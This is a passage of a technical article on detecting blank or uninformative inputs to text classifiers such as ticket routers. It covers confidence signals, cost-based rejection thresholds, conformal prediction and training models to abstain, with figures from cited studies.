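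A label given without evidence can still be correct. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes a test in which models judged claims with the evidence withheld. It does not count every definite verdict as an error, because a model may know the answer from memory. A ticket router has no memorized answer for a new customer's problem, but it can still guess correctly. The test results therefore need separate columns for whether the classifier gave a label and whether that label was correct.

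### Signals available at run time

Developers can use a test set to find weaknesses before or between releases. While the classifier is running, software has to judge each input without a correct label to compare against. Ordinary code can recognize empty strings and listed placeholders with certainty, so the following signals are useful mainly for fragments and unlisted placeholders.

| Signal | What it measures | When it fails |
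|---|---|---|
| Top probability or entropy | How strongly the output favors one label | The model has a confident default label |
| Distance from training data | How unusual the input is | The training data contains similar fragments |
| Difference from the blank output | How much the text changed the output | Irrelevant words change the output |
| Agreement | Whether repeated runs give the same label | Every run gives the same wrong label |
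| Stated confidence | The figure the model writes | The model writes a high figure for almost everything |
| Internal probe | Patterns in the model's internal activity | New inputs differ from those used to train the probe |

### Top probability and entropy

*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* provides the most direct evidence on top probability, from tests of Laya, a small open classifier. The tests placed a short labeled text inside 1,800 tokens of office boilerplate, such as room bookings and badge rules. In some requests, the software cut off the document before the labeled text, so Laya received only boilerplate.

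Laya's average top probability was 0.57 whether or not it had received the labeled text. Top probability distinguished the two cases no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, and did little better in two fine-tuned versions, at 0.53 and 0.55. Entropy and the gap between the two highest probabilities were about as uninformative, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.57.

The models had default answers. When asked about the sentiment of documents that contained only boilerplate, the released version gave its most common answer 90.7% of the time, and a version fine-tuned on short texts gave the same answer every time. For a version fine-tuned on long documents, missing evidence usually raised confidence on the sentiment question.

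When the evidence was present, 69% of that last version's answers passed a threshold of 0.9 and 18% of those were wrong, so the threshold looked useful. When the evidence was missing, 59% still passed, and 65% of those were wrong. A developer who chose the threshold using only complete texts would not see this problem. The documents were full of boilerplate, so these figures show what can happen without evidence but don't directly measure errors on blank inputs.

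Jev may have the same weakness. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a finding that Jev's confidence can stay high when it receives no information relevant to the answer. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested a related case by removing every correct choice from the lists of options. Jev's average confidence in its answers was still between 0.58 and 0.83, depending on the dataset.

Adding "none of the above" to those lists revealed some of what the top probability did not show. Jev chose that option for 95–100% of lists whose other options were picked at random, but for only 37% of lists drawn from European Court of Human Rights cases, where the wrong options were more plausible. The court cases may be the closer comparison for a router, because every department on its list is plausible for a blank ticket.

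### Out-of-scope detection

Chatbot developers have studied a related problem called out-of-scope detection, recognizing requests that fit none of the listed intents. Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared three classifiers in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, using CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents and 1,000 out-of-scope test messages. Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted with the label list and no examples, caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope messages. RoBERTa, a small fine-tuned model, caught 58.1%, and a simple classifier based on word counts caught 36.4%.

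Claude also wrongly rejected more of the 4,500 messages that did fit an intent. The published scores imply about 160 such errors, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa was also more accurate across all 4,500, at 96.0% compared with 89.2% for Claude.

The length of the label list can affect the result. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), every language model tested got better at detecting out-of-scope messages when software first shortened the list of possible intents. But cutting the list from ten departments to three doesn't make a fragment such as "hi, my account" any clearer.

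Some systems save money by sending a message to a language model only when a smaller classifier is unsure how to label it. The method in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) does this when the classifier's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If the classifier labels a blank ticket "Billing" with 0.91 confidence, the ticket would probably never reach the language model, even if that model were good at recognizing blank tickets.

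Good out-of-scope detection is weak evidence of good performance on near-empty inputs. A blank ticket may well belong to one of the departments, unlike an out-of-scope request. Messages in out-of-scope tests are also usually complete sentences. For *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2020), Gangal, Arora and colleagues had people write about 4,500 out-of-scope messages, told them to avoid gibberish, and removed every message shorter than three words. This kept the test from being too easy but excluded most near-empty inputs.

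### Distance from training data

Gangal and colleagues compared several ways to recognize unfamiliar messages without using any examples of them in training. The table gives the AUROC for separating out-of-scope messages from ordinary ones, using small neural networks:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.708 |
| Entropy | 0.769 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.814 |
| Local outlier factor, with a different training loss | 0.956 |
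| Closeness of the output to the label frequencies | 0.958 |
| Likelihood ratio (best version) | 0.982 |

The local outlier factor measures how isolated a message is by comparing how densely training examples surround it with how densely they surround its nearest neighbors. The likelihood ratio uses two language models, one trained on the training messages and one on copies with words replaced at random. A message counts as familiar if the first model assigns it a much higher probability than the second does.

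These methods can fail on near-empty inputs. If the training data contains tickets that say only "hello", each labeled with a department that someone looked up later, then a new "hello" lies very close to the training data, and a distance measure won't flag it. An empty text has no token probabilities to multiply, so its likelihood is 1, the highest possible, unless the model also scores an end-of-text marker. Developers who use a commercial model can't measure distance from its training data because they don't have that data.

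The closeness of the output to the label frequencies did surprisingly well, considering that it needs only the classifier's normal output. It measures how far the probabilities $p_k$ are from the label frequencies $r_k$ in the training data:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{r_k}.$$

A value near zero means that the classifier has returned roughly the base rates. If 90% of the training examples concern billing, an output of 0.90 for Billing looks confident by its top probability, but this measure shows that the text had little effect. The measure had almost no advantage over entropy on another dataset, where the labels were about equally common.

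### The difference from the output for a blank input

Contextual calibration, described earlier, corrects a prompted model's labels using its output for a blank text. Software can also store that output and compare it with the output for each real text. If the two are very close, the text may have contributed little to the label.

Ben-Levi and colleagues use a measure of this type for questions about images. They take the log probability of the correct answer given the question and subtract its log probability given the prompt "What is the answer?". For Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, the correct answer was about 3.3 times as probable with the text of a typical question from one academic test as with the generic prompt. On a set of radiology questions, the question text reduced the probability by about a third.

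The correct answer is unknown at run time, so a classifier has to use its chosen label $\hat{y}$ instead. Probabilities also have little room to rise when the blank output is already 0.91. Log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, avoid this compression. With $\varnothing$ for the blank text, the difference is

$$d(x) = \log\frac{p(\hat{y} \mid x)}{1-p(\hat{y} \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(\hat{y} \mid \varnothing)}{1-p(\hat{y} \mid \varnothing)}.$$

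If the blank output equals the true prior and the classifier follows Bayes's rule, $e^{d(x)}$ is how many times more probable the text is under the chosen label than under the others combined. Suppose the router's blank output is 0.91 for Billing and 0.045 for each of the other two departments:

| Ticket | Output | $d(x)$ | Change in the label's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | Billing, 0.91 | 0 | × 1 |
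| "hi, my account" | Billing, 0.92 | 0.13 | × 1.1 |
| "My invoice is wrong" | Billing, 0.99 | 2.28 | × 9.8 |
| "I can't log in" | Technical, 0.90 | 5.25 | × 191 |

The router's top probability is slightly higher for "hi, my account" than for "I can't log in". Comparing each output with the output for a blank input shows that the fragment barely changed the probabilities, while the login ticket changed the top label from the one the router gives a blank input.

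The signal fails when words change the output without providing evidence. The earlier example of tweets showed that vocabulary alone can push a model towards a label, so a meaningless fragment could produce a large difference. The result also depends on which blank text the developer uses. If the model's most likely reply to the blank text is that the message is empty, the rescaled label probabilities for that text may be mostly noise.

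A small difference doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Most of a company's blank tickets may be technical, and the router may have learned this. The measure shows how much the text contributed, but not whether the default is justified. The studies discussed here did not test the measure on near-empty texts.

### Agreement across samples and prompts

Developers who can't see token probabilities sometimes run the same input several times and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence. In Cook and Song's comparison, doing this with ten samples gave an average AUROC of 0.569 for telling right labels from wrong ones, far below the 0.74–0.77 for most methods that use label probabilities. For Gemma 4 31B, a large open model from Google, the AUROC was only 0.515. Gemma's ten samples must have agreed almost always, because they gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.196, close to the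 0.199 from assuming 100% confidence every time.

The sampling settings help explain this. Cook and Song set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.5. This squares the probabilities and rescales them. For a blank ticket, a probability of 0.91 for Billing becomes 0.995, and ten samples will all be "Billing" about 95% of the time. When they are, the ticket gets a confidence of 100%, although repeating the run added no evidence.

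Changing the prompt is a stronger test than repeating it. If the developer reorders the departments and the blank ticket's label changes, the label depended on the order. Reordering would expose a model that always picks the first option, as Grok 3 did in the earlier test with meaningless labels, but it would miss a preference for a particular name, such as Command's for "RV". Renaming the labels might reveal that preference, but a model can also keep choosing the same department under every name, so answers that agree across prompts can still be wrong.

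### Stated confidence

Asking the model for its confidence worked a little better than sampling in Cook and Song's tests, but worse than using label probabilities. When the model wrote a percentage after the label, the average AUROC was 0.658, compared with 0.618 when it wrote the percentage first. The AUROC was higher, at 0.741, when the software instead asked the model in a follow-up question whether its label was true and read the probability of "True". These figures come from ordinary texts, so they don't measure how well any method recognizes a blank one.

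A model can also state low confidence and answer anyway. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned zero, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty, which they varied up to 100 points. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if confidence is at least 10/11, or about 91%. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

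The researchers then had code apply the threshold to the confidence the models had stated. On a set of very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of each of the ten models in their main comparison. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores were still below zero, so a program that always abstained would have done better. Stated confidence was somewhat useful, but too inaccurate to justify answering at those penalties.

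In a ticket router, an instruction to abstain when unsure may therefore have no effect even if the model writes "50%" beside its label, so software has to read the figure and act on it. The questions in this study were complete but difficult, and a model may respond differently when the text is plainly missing.

### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. Ben-Levi and colleagues used probes to look for "mirage" answers, which appear to describe an image but don't depend on it. They ran each question with and without its image, and labeled the answer a mirage if both runs gave the same answer in similar words. They labeled it a non-mirage if the answer produced without the image stated that the image was missing or expressed uncertainty about it.

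The simplest probe used only the internal activity from the run with the image. Written $h$ for a list of those numbers, its estimate is

$$p(\text{mirage} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a probe trained on closely matched radiology questions was 72.0% accurate. A classifier that used only the words of the answers reached 59.1%, so the internal activity seems to contain information that the wording doesn't.

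Subtracting the model's internal activity without the image from its activity with the image raised the probe's accuracy to 96.0% on the radiology questions and 77.4% across three tests combined. This is like comparing a text's output with the blank output, but with internal activity instead of outputs. The high accuracy may be partly circular, because the researchers defined a mirage by how similar the two responses were, and the probe received the difference between the activity behind those same responses.

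The results are also correlational, and the labels came from simple text-matching rules, so the probes may have learned something other than whether a model used the image. The equivalent for a ticket router would be to run each ticket with and without its message and train a probe on the difference. This requires an open model and a set of fragments with reference labels. A company that uses a commercial model through an online service usually can't do this, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

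## Deciding when to withhold a label

A signal such as top probability affects customers only when a rule turns it into a decision to assign or withhold a label. The standard rule compares the harm from a wrong label with the effort of having a person look at the text.

### The cost rule

Suppose a wrong label costs a company $C_e$, a review by an employee costs $C_r$, and a right label costs nothing. If the chosen label has probability $p$ of being right, assigning it costs $(1-p)\,C_e$ on average. This is cheaper than a review when

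$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_r, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

If a misrouted ticket costs 20 and a review costs 2, the confidence threshold for assigning a label is 1 − 2/20, or 0.90. A label with a 95% chance of being right has an expected cost of 1, which is less than the cost of a review, so the router should assign it. At 85% the expected cost is 3, so an employee should read the ticket.

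*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces this rule to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. The rule gives the lowest average cost if $p$ is the true probability, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody knows that probability exactly in practice. An estimate can be enough, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes. A router that reports 0.95 for labels that are right 99% of the time still makes the right decision if both figures are on the same side of the threshold.

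### Savings on IT tickets

In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) tested the rule on 47,837 public IT support requests in eight categories, with a median length of 175 characters. The study assigned a penalty of 0 for a correct route, 1 for human triage and 5 for a wrong route, so the break-even probability of a correct route is 0.80. Gupta trained a simple word-frequency classifier on 33,486 tickets, used another 4,784 to choose the threshold, and tested the threshold on the remaining 9,567.

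| Threshold | Tickets routed automatically | Accuracy on those tickets | Average cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

The chosen threshold of 0.60 cut the average cost by 38.1% (95% interval, 35.7–40.4%) and lowered the share of all tickets sent to the wrong place from 15.3% to 3.5%.

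The best threshold was below 0.80 because this classifier was underconfident. The table implies that tickets with a confidence between 0.60 and 0.70 were right about 85% of the time, which is enough to justify routing them, while those between 0.50 and 0.60 were right about 73% of the time, which is too low. A developer therefore has to find the confidence score at which actual accuracy crosses the break-even point, and that score can be far from the break-even figure.

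Gupta also prompted four language models, each with and without examples, on 1,000 of the test tickets. The most accurate, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, got 47.7% right, compared with 87.9% for a small fine-tuned model. All were overconfident. GPT-4o-mini with examples reported a confidence of 100% for every ticket and was right on 45.9%.

Gupta then recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy of labels with similar scores, without changing the order of the scores. This lowered GPT-4o-mini's expected calibration error from 0.541 to 0.021 by giving every ticket a confidence of 48%. That figure was close to the model's average accuracy but couldn't separate right labels from wrong ones. At the break-even threshold, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt sent every ticket to a person. The eighth, Haiku with examples, routed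 19 tickets, all correctly.

The comparison used small models, and their prompts contained category names and at most 24 examples but no definitions of vague categories such as "Miscellaneous", so it doesn't show that language models are unsuitable for routing. The costs are also assumptions. Gupta tried 16 combinations, and a threshold beat both routing everything and routing nothing in 14 of them.

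### Why the rule fails on blank inputs

Suppose a review costs 2, a wrong label costs 20, and the router reports a confidence of 0.95 on blank tickets but is right on only 40% of them. Under the rule, the expected cost of labeling is 0.05 × 20, or 1, which is less than the cost of a review, so the router assigns the label. The actual average cost of labeling is 0.60 × 20, or 12.

Raising the threshold is an expensive way to catch blank tickets. Suppose a batch of 10,000 tickets includes 50 blank ones and 4,000 ordinary ones that the model labels with a confidence of 0.95, and 96% of those ordinary tickets are labeled correctly. A threshold of 0.96 sends both groups to review. This saves 10 on each blank ticket, or 500 in total. But reviewing an ordinary ticket costs 2, while labeling it costs 0.80, so the higher threshold adds 1.20 for each of the 4,000 ordinary tickets, or 4,800 in total.

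Recalibration doesn't help either, because it uses only the score. It replaces 0.95 with the average accuracy on all tickets that score 0.95, and nearly all of those are ordinary. The router needs other information to tell the two groups apart, and for a blank ticket that information is in the text itself.

### A sequence of checks

A router can run several checks in order, starting with the cheapest and most certain:

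1. Clean the text, then test whether anything is left and whether it matches a known placeholder.
2. Judge whether the remaining text is enough to choose a label.
3. Compare the classifier's confidence with the cost threshold.
4. If the ticket fails any check, ask the customer a question or send the ticket to an employee.

The right response in the last step depends on which check the ticket failed:

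| Ticket | Where it stops | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Three line breaks | Blank test | Ask the customer to write again |
| "hi, my account" | Sufficiency | Ask what is wrong with the account |
| A complaint about both an invoice and a broken login | Confidence | An employee decides |
| "refund" | Passes every check | Billing |

The cost rule assumes that a reviewer finds the right label. If an employee has only the blank ticket to go on and also guesses right 40% of the time, review costs 2 for the employee's time plus 12 for the errors, which is worse than labeling the ticket automatically. If asking the customer costs 3, including the delay, it is much cheaper than either option, provided the customer answers.

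A company that has followed up on its blank tickets can apply the cost rule to the results. If 95% of the tickets concerned billing, labeling a blank ticket Billing has an expected cost of 1, so a question isn't worth asking. If 68% were technical, labeling one Technical has an expected cost of 6.4, so the company should ask.

The software should send the question itself. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), language models recognize ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification.

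### Testing for blank text after preprocessing

The test for blank input has to come after any step that removes characters, as Wikipedia's search engine illustrates. When a search finds few or no results, a program called TextCat guesses the language of the query so the search engine can try the Wikipedia in that language. TextCat compares the query's short sequences of characters with a profile of each language, adds up the penalties for mismatches, and picks the language with the lowest total.

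A developer reported on Phabricator, Wikimedia's task tracker, that a search for the number 14786430410001720363 on English Wikipedia had returned results from Arabic Wikipedia. TextCat had removed all the digits because they aren't word characters. The remaining empty string scored zero, the best possible score, for every language, and Arabic usually won the tie because its code, "ar", comes first alphabetically. The original query would have passed a length test because it had 20 characters.

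The developers also added a test for strings that match every language badly. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement Ability to Compare TextCat Scores to Max Cost* gives the example of a Tamil query compared only with other languages' profiles, where its cost is close to the maximum for every language. This test is useful for unfamiliar scripts, but it isn't designed to catch an empty string, whose cost is zero.

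Not all uninformative strings become empty. A later search for four dashes on English Wikipedia was identified as Chinese. The developers' review, *Another look at multi-hyphen tokens on enwiki and zhwiki*, found that one of the Chinese profiles was heavily skewed towards repeated dashes and periods. A router therefore needs explicit tests for both punctuation and empty strings.

Apache Tika's *Language Detection* describes a tool that deletes web addresses and e-mail addresses before it identifies a language, so a message that contains only a link ends up empty. A ticket system that strips signatures or quoted replies can also leave a message empty. The blank test should therefore run on the exact string that will go into the prompt. A placeholder such as "N/A" should count as blank only if it is the whole message, because "The invoice shows N/A as the total" is a billing complaint.

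### Judging whether a text is sufficient

Exact tests can't recognize a fragment such as "hi, my account", but a language model may be able to. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) prompts the model to decide whether the available information is sufficient, without answering the task itself. The model replies "A" to answer or "S" to seek more information, and software reads the probabilities of the two letters. This works like the sufficiency field described earlier, but it uses a separate request.

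A model's judgment of whether a text contains enough information can change between runs. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a model that checked the same passage twice to see whether it stated how much Metallica had earned from a 2004 tour. In one run, the model judged the passage sufficient. In the other, it judged it insufficient on the grounds that the figure covered the band's total earnings. To address this, the paper has the model name the missing information and then check whether the text contains it. A ticket router could also ask the customer for that information.

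Deciding whether to withhold a label is harder when the text is related to the answer. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) gave models passages with multiple-choice questions about which disease a drug treats, and included "not enough information" as an option. Some passages named only the broader family of the disease, such as hyperlipidemia when the answer was familial hyperlipidemia. Others discussed the drug without naming the disease or its family. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, abstained on 83.8% of the questions when the passage named neither, but on only 55.3% when the passage named the family. When the model answered questions with passages that named the family, it was right 59.4% of the time.

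The two sets of questions could have differed in difficulty, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited 130 passages that named the exact disease. Replacing the disease's name with the name of its disease family lowered abstention by 17.4 percentage points compared with deleting the sentences that mentioned the disease. A larger model, a confidence filter and an instruction to abstain when the passage named only a broad category all failed to solve the problem.

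*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found a similar effect with legal questions whose supporting passages had been removed. The score for correctly declining was 95.0% when the remaining text was random, but 74–77% when search methods had picked passages on the same topic. A ticket fragment that mentions an account may therefore be riskier than a blank ticket, because it suggests a subject without showing which department should handle it.

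A stricter check also rejects more texts that contain enough information to label. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, altered images and questions so that some questions no longer had a supported answer. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of these and answered 60.7% of the intact questions correctly. When a second copy of the model checked each answer, abstention on the altered questions rose to 82.9%, but accuracy on the intact ones fell to 38.2%. A similar check in a ticket router would leave many clear tickets unlabeled.

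### Selective prediction

Researchers use the term selective prediction for systems that may decline to answer, and they evaluate such systems with two figures. If a classifier labels $C$ of $N$ inputs correctly and $E$ incorrectly, and withholds the rest, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}.$$

With the threshold of 0.60, Gupta's word-frequency classifier had a coverage of 70.5% and a selective risk of 5.0%. Neither figure is useful alone, because a classifier can reduce its risk by labeling only the easiest texts.

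Better information about which answers are right can improve both coverage and selective risk. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate scorer to predict whether an answer from Qwen3-14B was correct. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the scorer raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence. On questions from a different dataset, the same scorer did worse than always abstaining would have. A scorer trained on ordinary tickets might fail on fragments in the same way.

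### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right label. Suppose a company wants this to happen at least $1-\alpha$ of the time, and the classifier gives label $k$ a probability of $p_k$. A common version works as follows:

1. Take $n$ labeled texts that the classifier didn't train on. Score each one as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the right label.
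2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
3. For a new text, return every label for which $1-p_k$ is at most $q$.

With 999 texts and $\alpha = 0.10$, $q$ is the 900th score. As with the AI-text detectors' separate thresholds, the score of a new text from the same mix is equally likely to have any rank, so the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time. This holds no matter how badly calibrated the classifier is. Papers on the method call this share "coverage", but that term also refers to the share of inputs that receive a label, so "inclusion rate" is clearer.

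A router can assign a label when the set contains exactly one and withhold it otherwise. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues warn that the error rate among the assigned labels isn't $\alpha$. With two possible labels, a set that contains both is never wrong and an empty set is always wrong. If the overall error rate is exactly $\alpha$, then

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{one label}) = \frac{\alpha - P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{one label})}.$$

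If $\alpha$ is 5%, no sets are empty and 40% contain one label, the router mislabels 12.5% of the texts it labels.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all inputs. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a skin-image classifier used on a population that is 95% white and 5% black. It can meet a 90% guarantee with an inclusion rate of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients. The inclusion rate for blank tickets can be even lower because they are rarer. If they make up 0.5% of the tickets and their sets never contain the right label, an inclusion rate of 90.5% on the other tickets is enough to meet the guarantee.

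*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee the same inclusion rate for every possible input without further assumptions. But a company can run the procedure separately for blank tickets. Suppose the router always gives them 0.91 for Billing, 0.06 for Technical and 0.03 for Complaint, and follow-up shows that 27% were about billing, 68% were technical and 5% were complaints. The scores are 0.09 for 27% of the tickets, 0.94 for 68% and 0.97 for 5%. With a 90% target, $q$ is 0.94, so the set contains Billing and Technical, and the router withholds the label.

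Separate calibration requires following up blank tickets with customers, and it can't help with blank film reviews, which have no right label.

### Training models to abstain when evidence is missing

Developers can instead train a model to detect missing evidence, as other researchers did with blank images and truncated answers. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari, 2026) studies systems that save memory by discarding seemingly unimportant parts of a long text. If a discarded part contains the answer, the model may invent one.

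Researchers made training examples by deleting tokens from passages and measuring how much remained of each phrase needed for the answer. The model had to answer if at least 80% of every phrase remained, and say that it couldn't if less than 30% of any phrase remained. They left out the cases in between. After training on about 2,600 examples, Qwen2.5-7B gave confident wrong answers to 7 of 366 questions whose evidence had been deleted, down from 232 before training.

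Instructing a model to abstain was less selective than training it to. When 80% of the text remained, an untrained model prompted to abstain if the evidence was insufficient declined about half of the questions it could have answered. A model trained on several deletion patterns declined 6–10% of them.

The model trained on several deletion patterns responded to what the text contained, not just to how much of it was left. In one test, the researchers made two half-length versions of each of 22 answerable passages, one keeping the most important tokens and the other keeping the least important. The model answered questions about the versions with the important tokens and declined all 22 about the others. It may still struggle when most of a text remains but the deciding phrase is missing. An earlier version, trained on one deletion pattern, repeatedly invented answers in four of seven such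 cases.

A model may answer even when its reasoning states that information is missing. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B's reasoning identified the gap in nearly four-fifths of unanswerable questions, and that the model still gave an answer in 42.7% of those cases.

Training on a single problem, which asked for the cost of a payphone call but left out the initial rate, reduced this to 4.5%. One copy of the model was told to abstain if the problem was unanswerable. Training moved the word probabilities of a second copy, which had no instruction, closer to those of the first. Ten updates raised correct abstention on new questions from 47.0% to 86.1%, compared with 74.8% when the original model was given the instruction directly. False abstention on answerable questions rose from 0% to 3.2%.

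The example worked because it was missing information. When Li and Gu restored the sentence with the initial rate and trained on that version, correct abstention stayed at 45.8%. Training on a nearly empty example, a request to answer "a general question" with no question supplied, raised correct abstention to 76.2% with only 0.6% false abstention. These tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters and didn't involve choosing from a label set, so they show that abstention can be easy to teach but not how well the method would work for a router.

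*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained to abstain often fail to do so in other domains, and that fine-tuning can erode the behavior. A company that retrains its router on new tickets should therefore include blank tickets, fragments and short texts that clearly fit a label in every round of training.

### What withholding a label costs

Withholding a label does more harm for some messages than for others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for sending an input to review depends on the input. This variation matters most for urgent messages. If someone who texts "fire" to an emergency line waits an hour for a reviewer, the delay may be as harmful as a wrong label.

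Some wrong labels also do more harm than others. Suppose 1% of the messages that say only "help" are emergencies, and that on a common scale of harm, treating a message as urgent counts as 5 and missing an emergency counts as 10,000. Treating the message as routine then has an expected harm of 100, compared with 5 for treating it as urgent, so a person should respond at once even though the message is 99% likely to be routine. An automatic request for more detail can go out at the same time, but it shouldn't delay the response.

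Length rules can exclude speakers of some languages. Chinese and Japanese don't normally put spaces between words, so software that counts words by looking for spaces may count a whole sentence as one word. Character counts can also mislead. "退款", Chinese for "refund", has only two characters but is enough to identify the right department. Apache Tika uses single Chinese and Japanese characters as evidence because each carries much more information than a letter does.

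Withheld labels also leave gaps in a company's data, and the gaps affect some kinds of tickets more than others. If a minimum word count removes most Chinese tickets, a report on common complaints will mostly leave out those customers. Even dropping blank tickets shifts the percentages slightly. In the earlier example where technical faults often broke the contact form, technical messages made up 30% of all messages but 29.1% of those with text. The company should include every unlabeled ticket in its counts and record why it has no label.

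Reviewers' time is also limited. The best threshold in Gupta's test left 29.5% of tickets for people to sort. Gupta assumed that each review has a fixed cost and gives the correct result, but long queues cause delays and tired reviewers make mistakes. If overload raises the review cost in the earlier example from 2 to 4, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80. Automatically returning blank tickets to customers leaves reviewers more time for tickets they can resolve.

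### Minimum length or a test of sufficiency

A minimum length takes little computation, is predictable and is easy to explain. Wikimedia Phabricator's *TextCat Improvement Deployment* reports that Wikipedia's developers set a three-character minimum for the program that guesses a search's language, after finding no useful measure of confidence. Their later review of about 5,000 searches found that the program filtered out few queries as too short or too ambiguous. The rule suits this task because most characters add some evidence, as in AI-text detection, and a search still returns its ordinary results when the program skips the language guess.

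Length is a worse guide for ticket routing, where one word can decide the label. But a length rule can look better than it is when most of the test texts are very short or very long. In Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari's data, almost all heavily cut passages had lost their evidence and almost all lightly cut ones had kept it. A rule based only on how much text remained was right about whether to answer or abstain 93% of the time. The trained model scored 86%, although its answers also had to be correct.

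The result changed when half of each passage remained and the two cases were about equally common. The length rule then scored 54%, and the model trained on several deletion patterns scored 69%. A company comparing the two approaches should therefore test them on informative and uninformative tickets of the same length.

A sufficiency test can separate "refund" from "I was trying to", but it needs an extra model request, can give different results between runs, and tends to accept fragments that mention a relevant topic. A company can limit these extra requests by testing only short tickets, then using only the test result to decide whether to withhold the label. Apache Tika similarly uses length to switch to a model built for short texts when an input has fewer than 200 characters or yields fewer than 200 short character sequences and similar features. The second condition catches a long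 run of spaces followed by one word.
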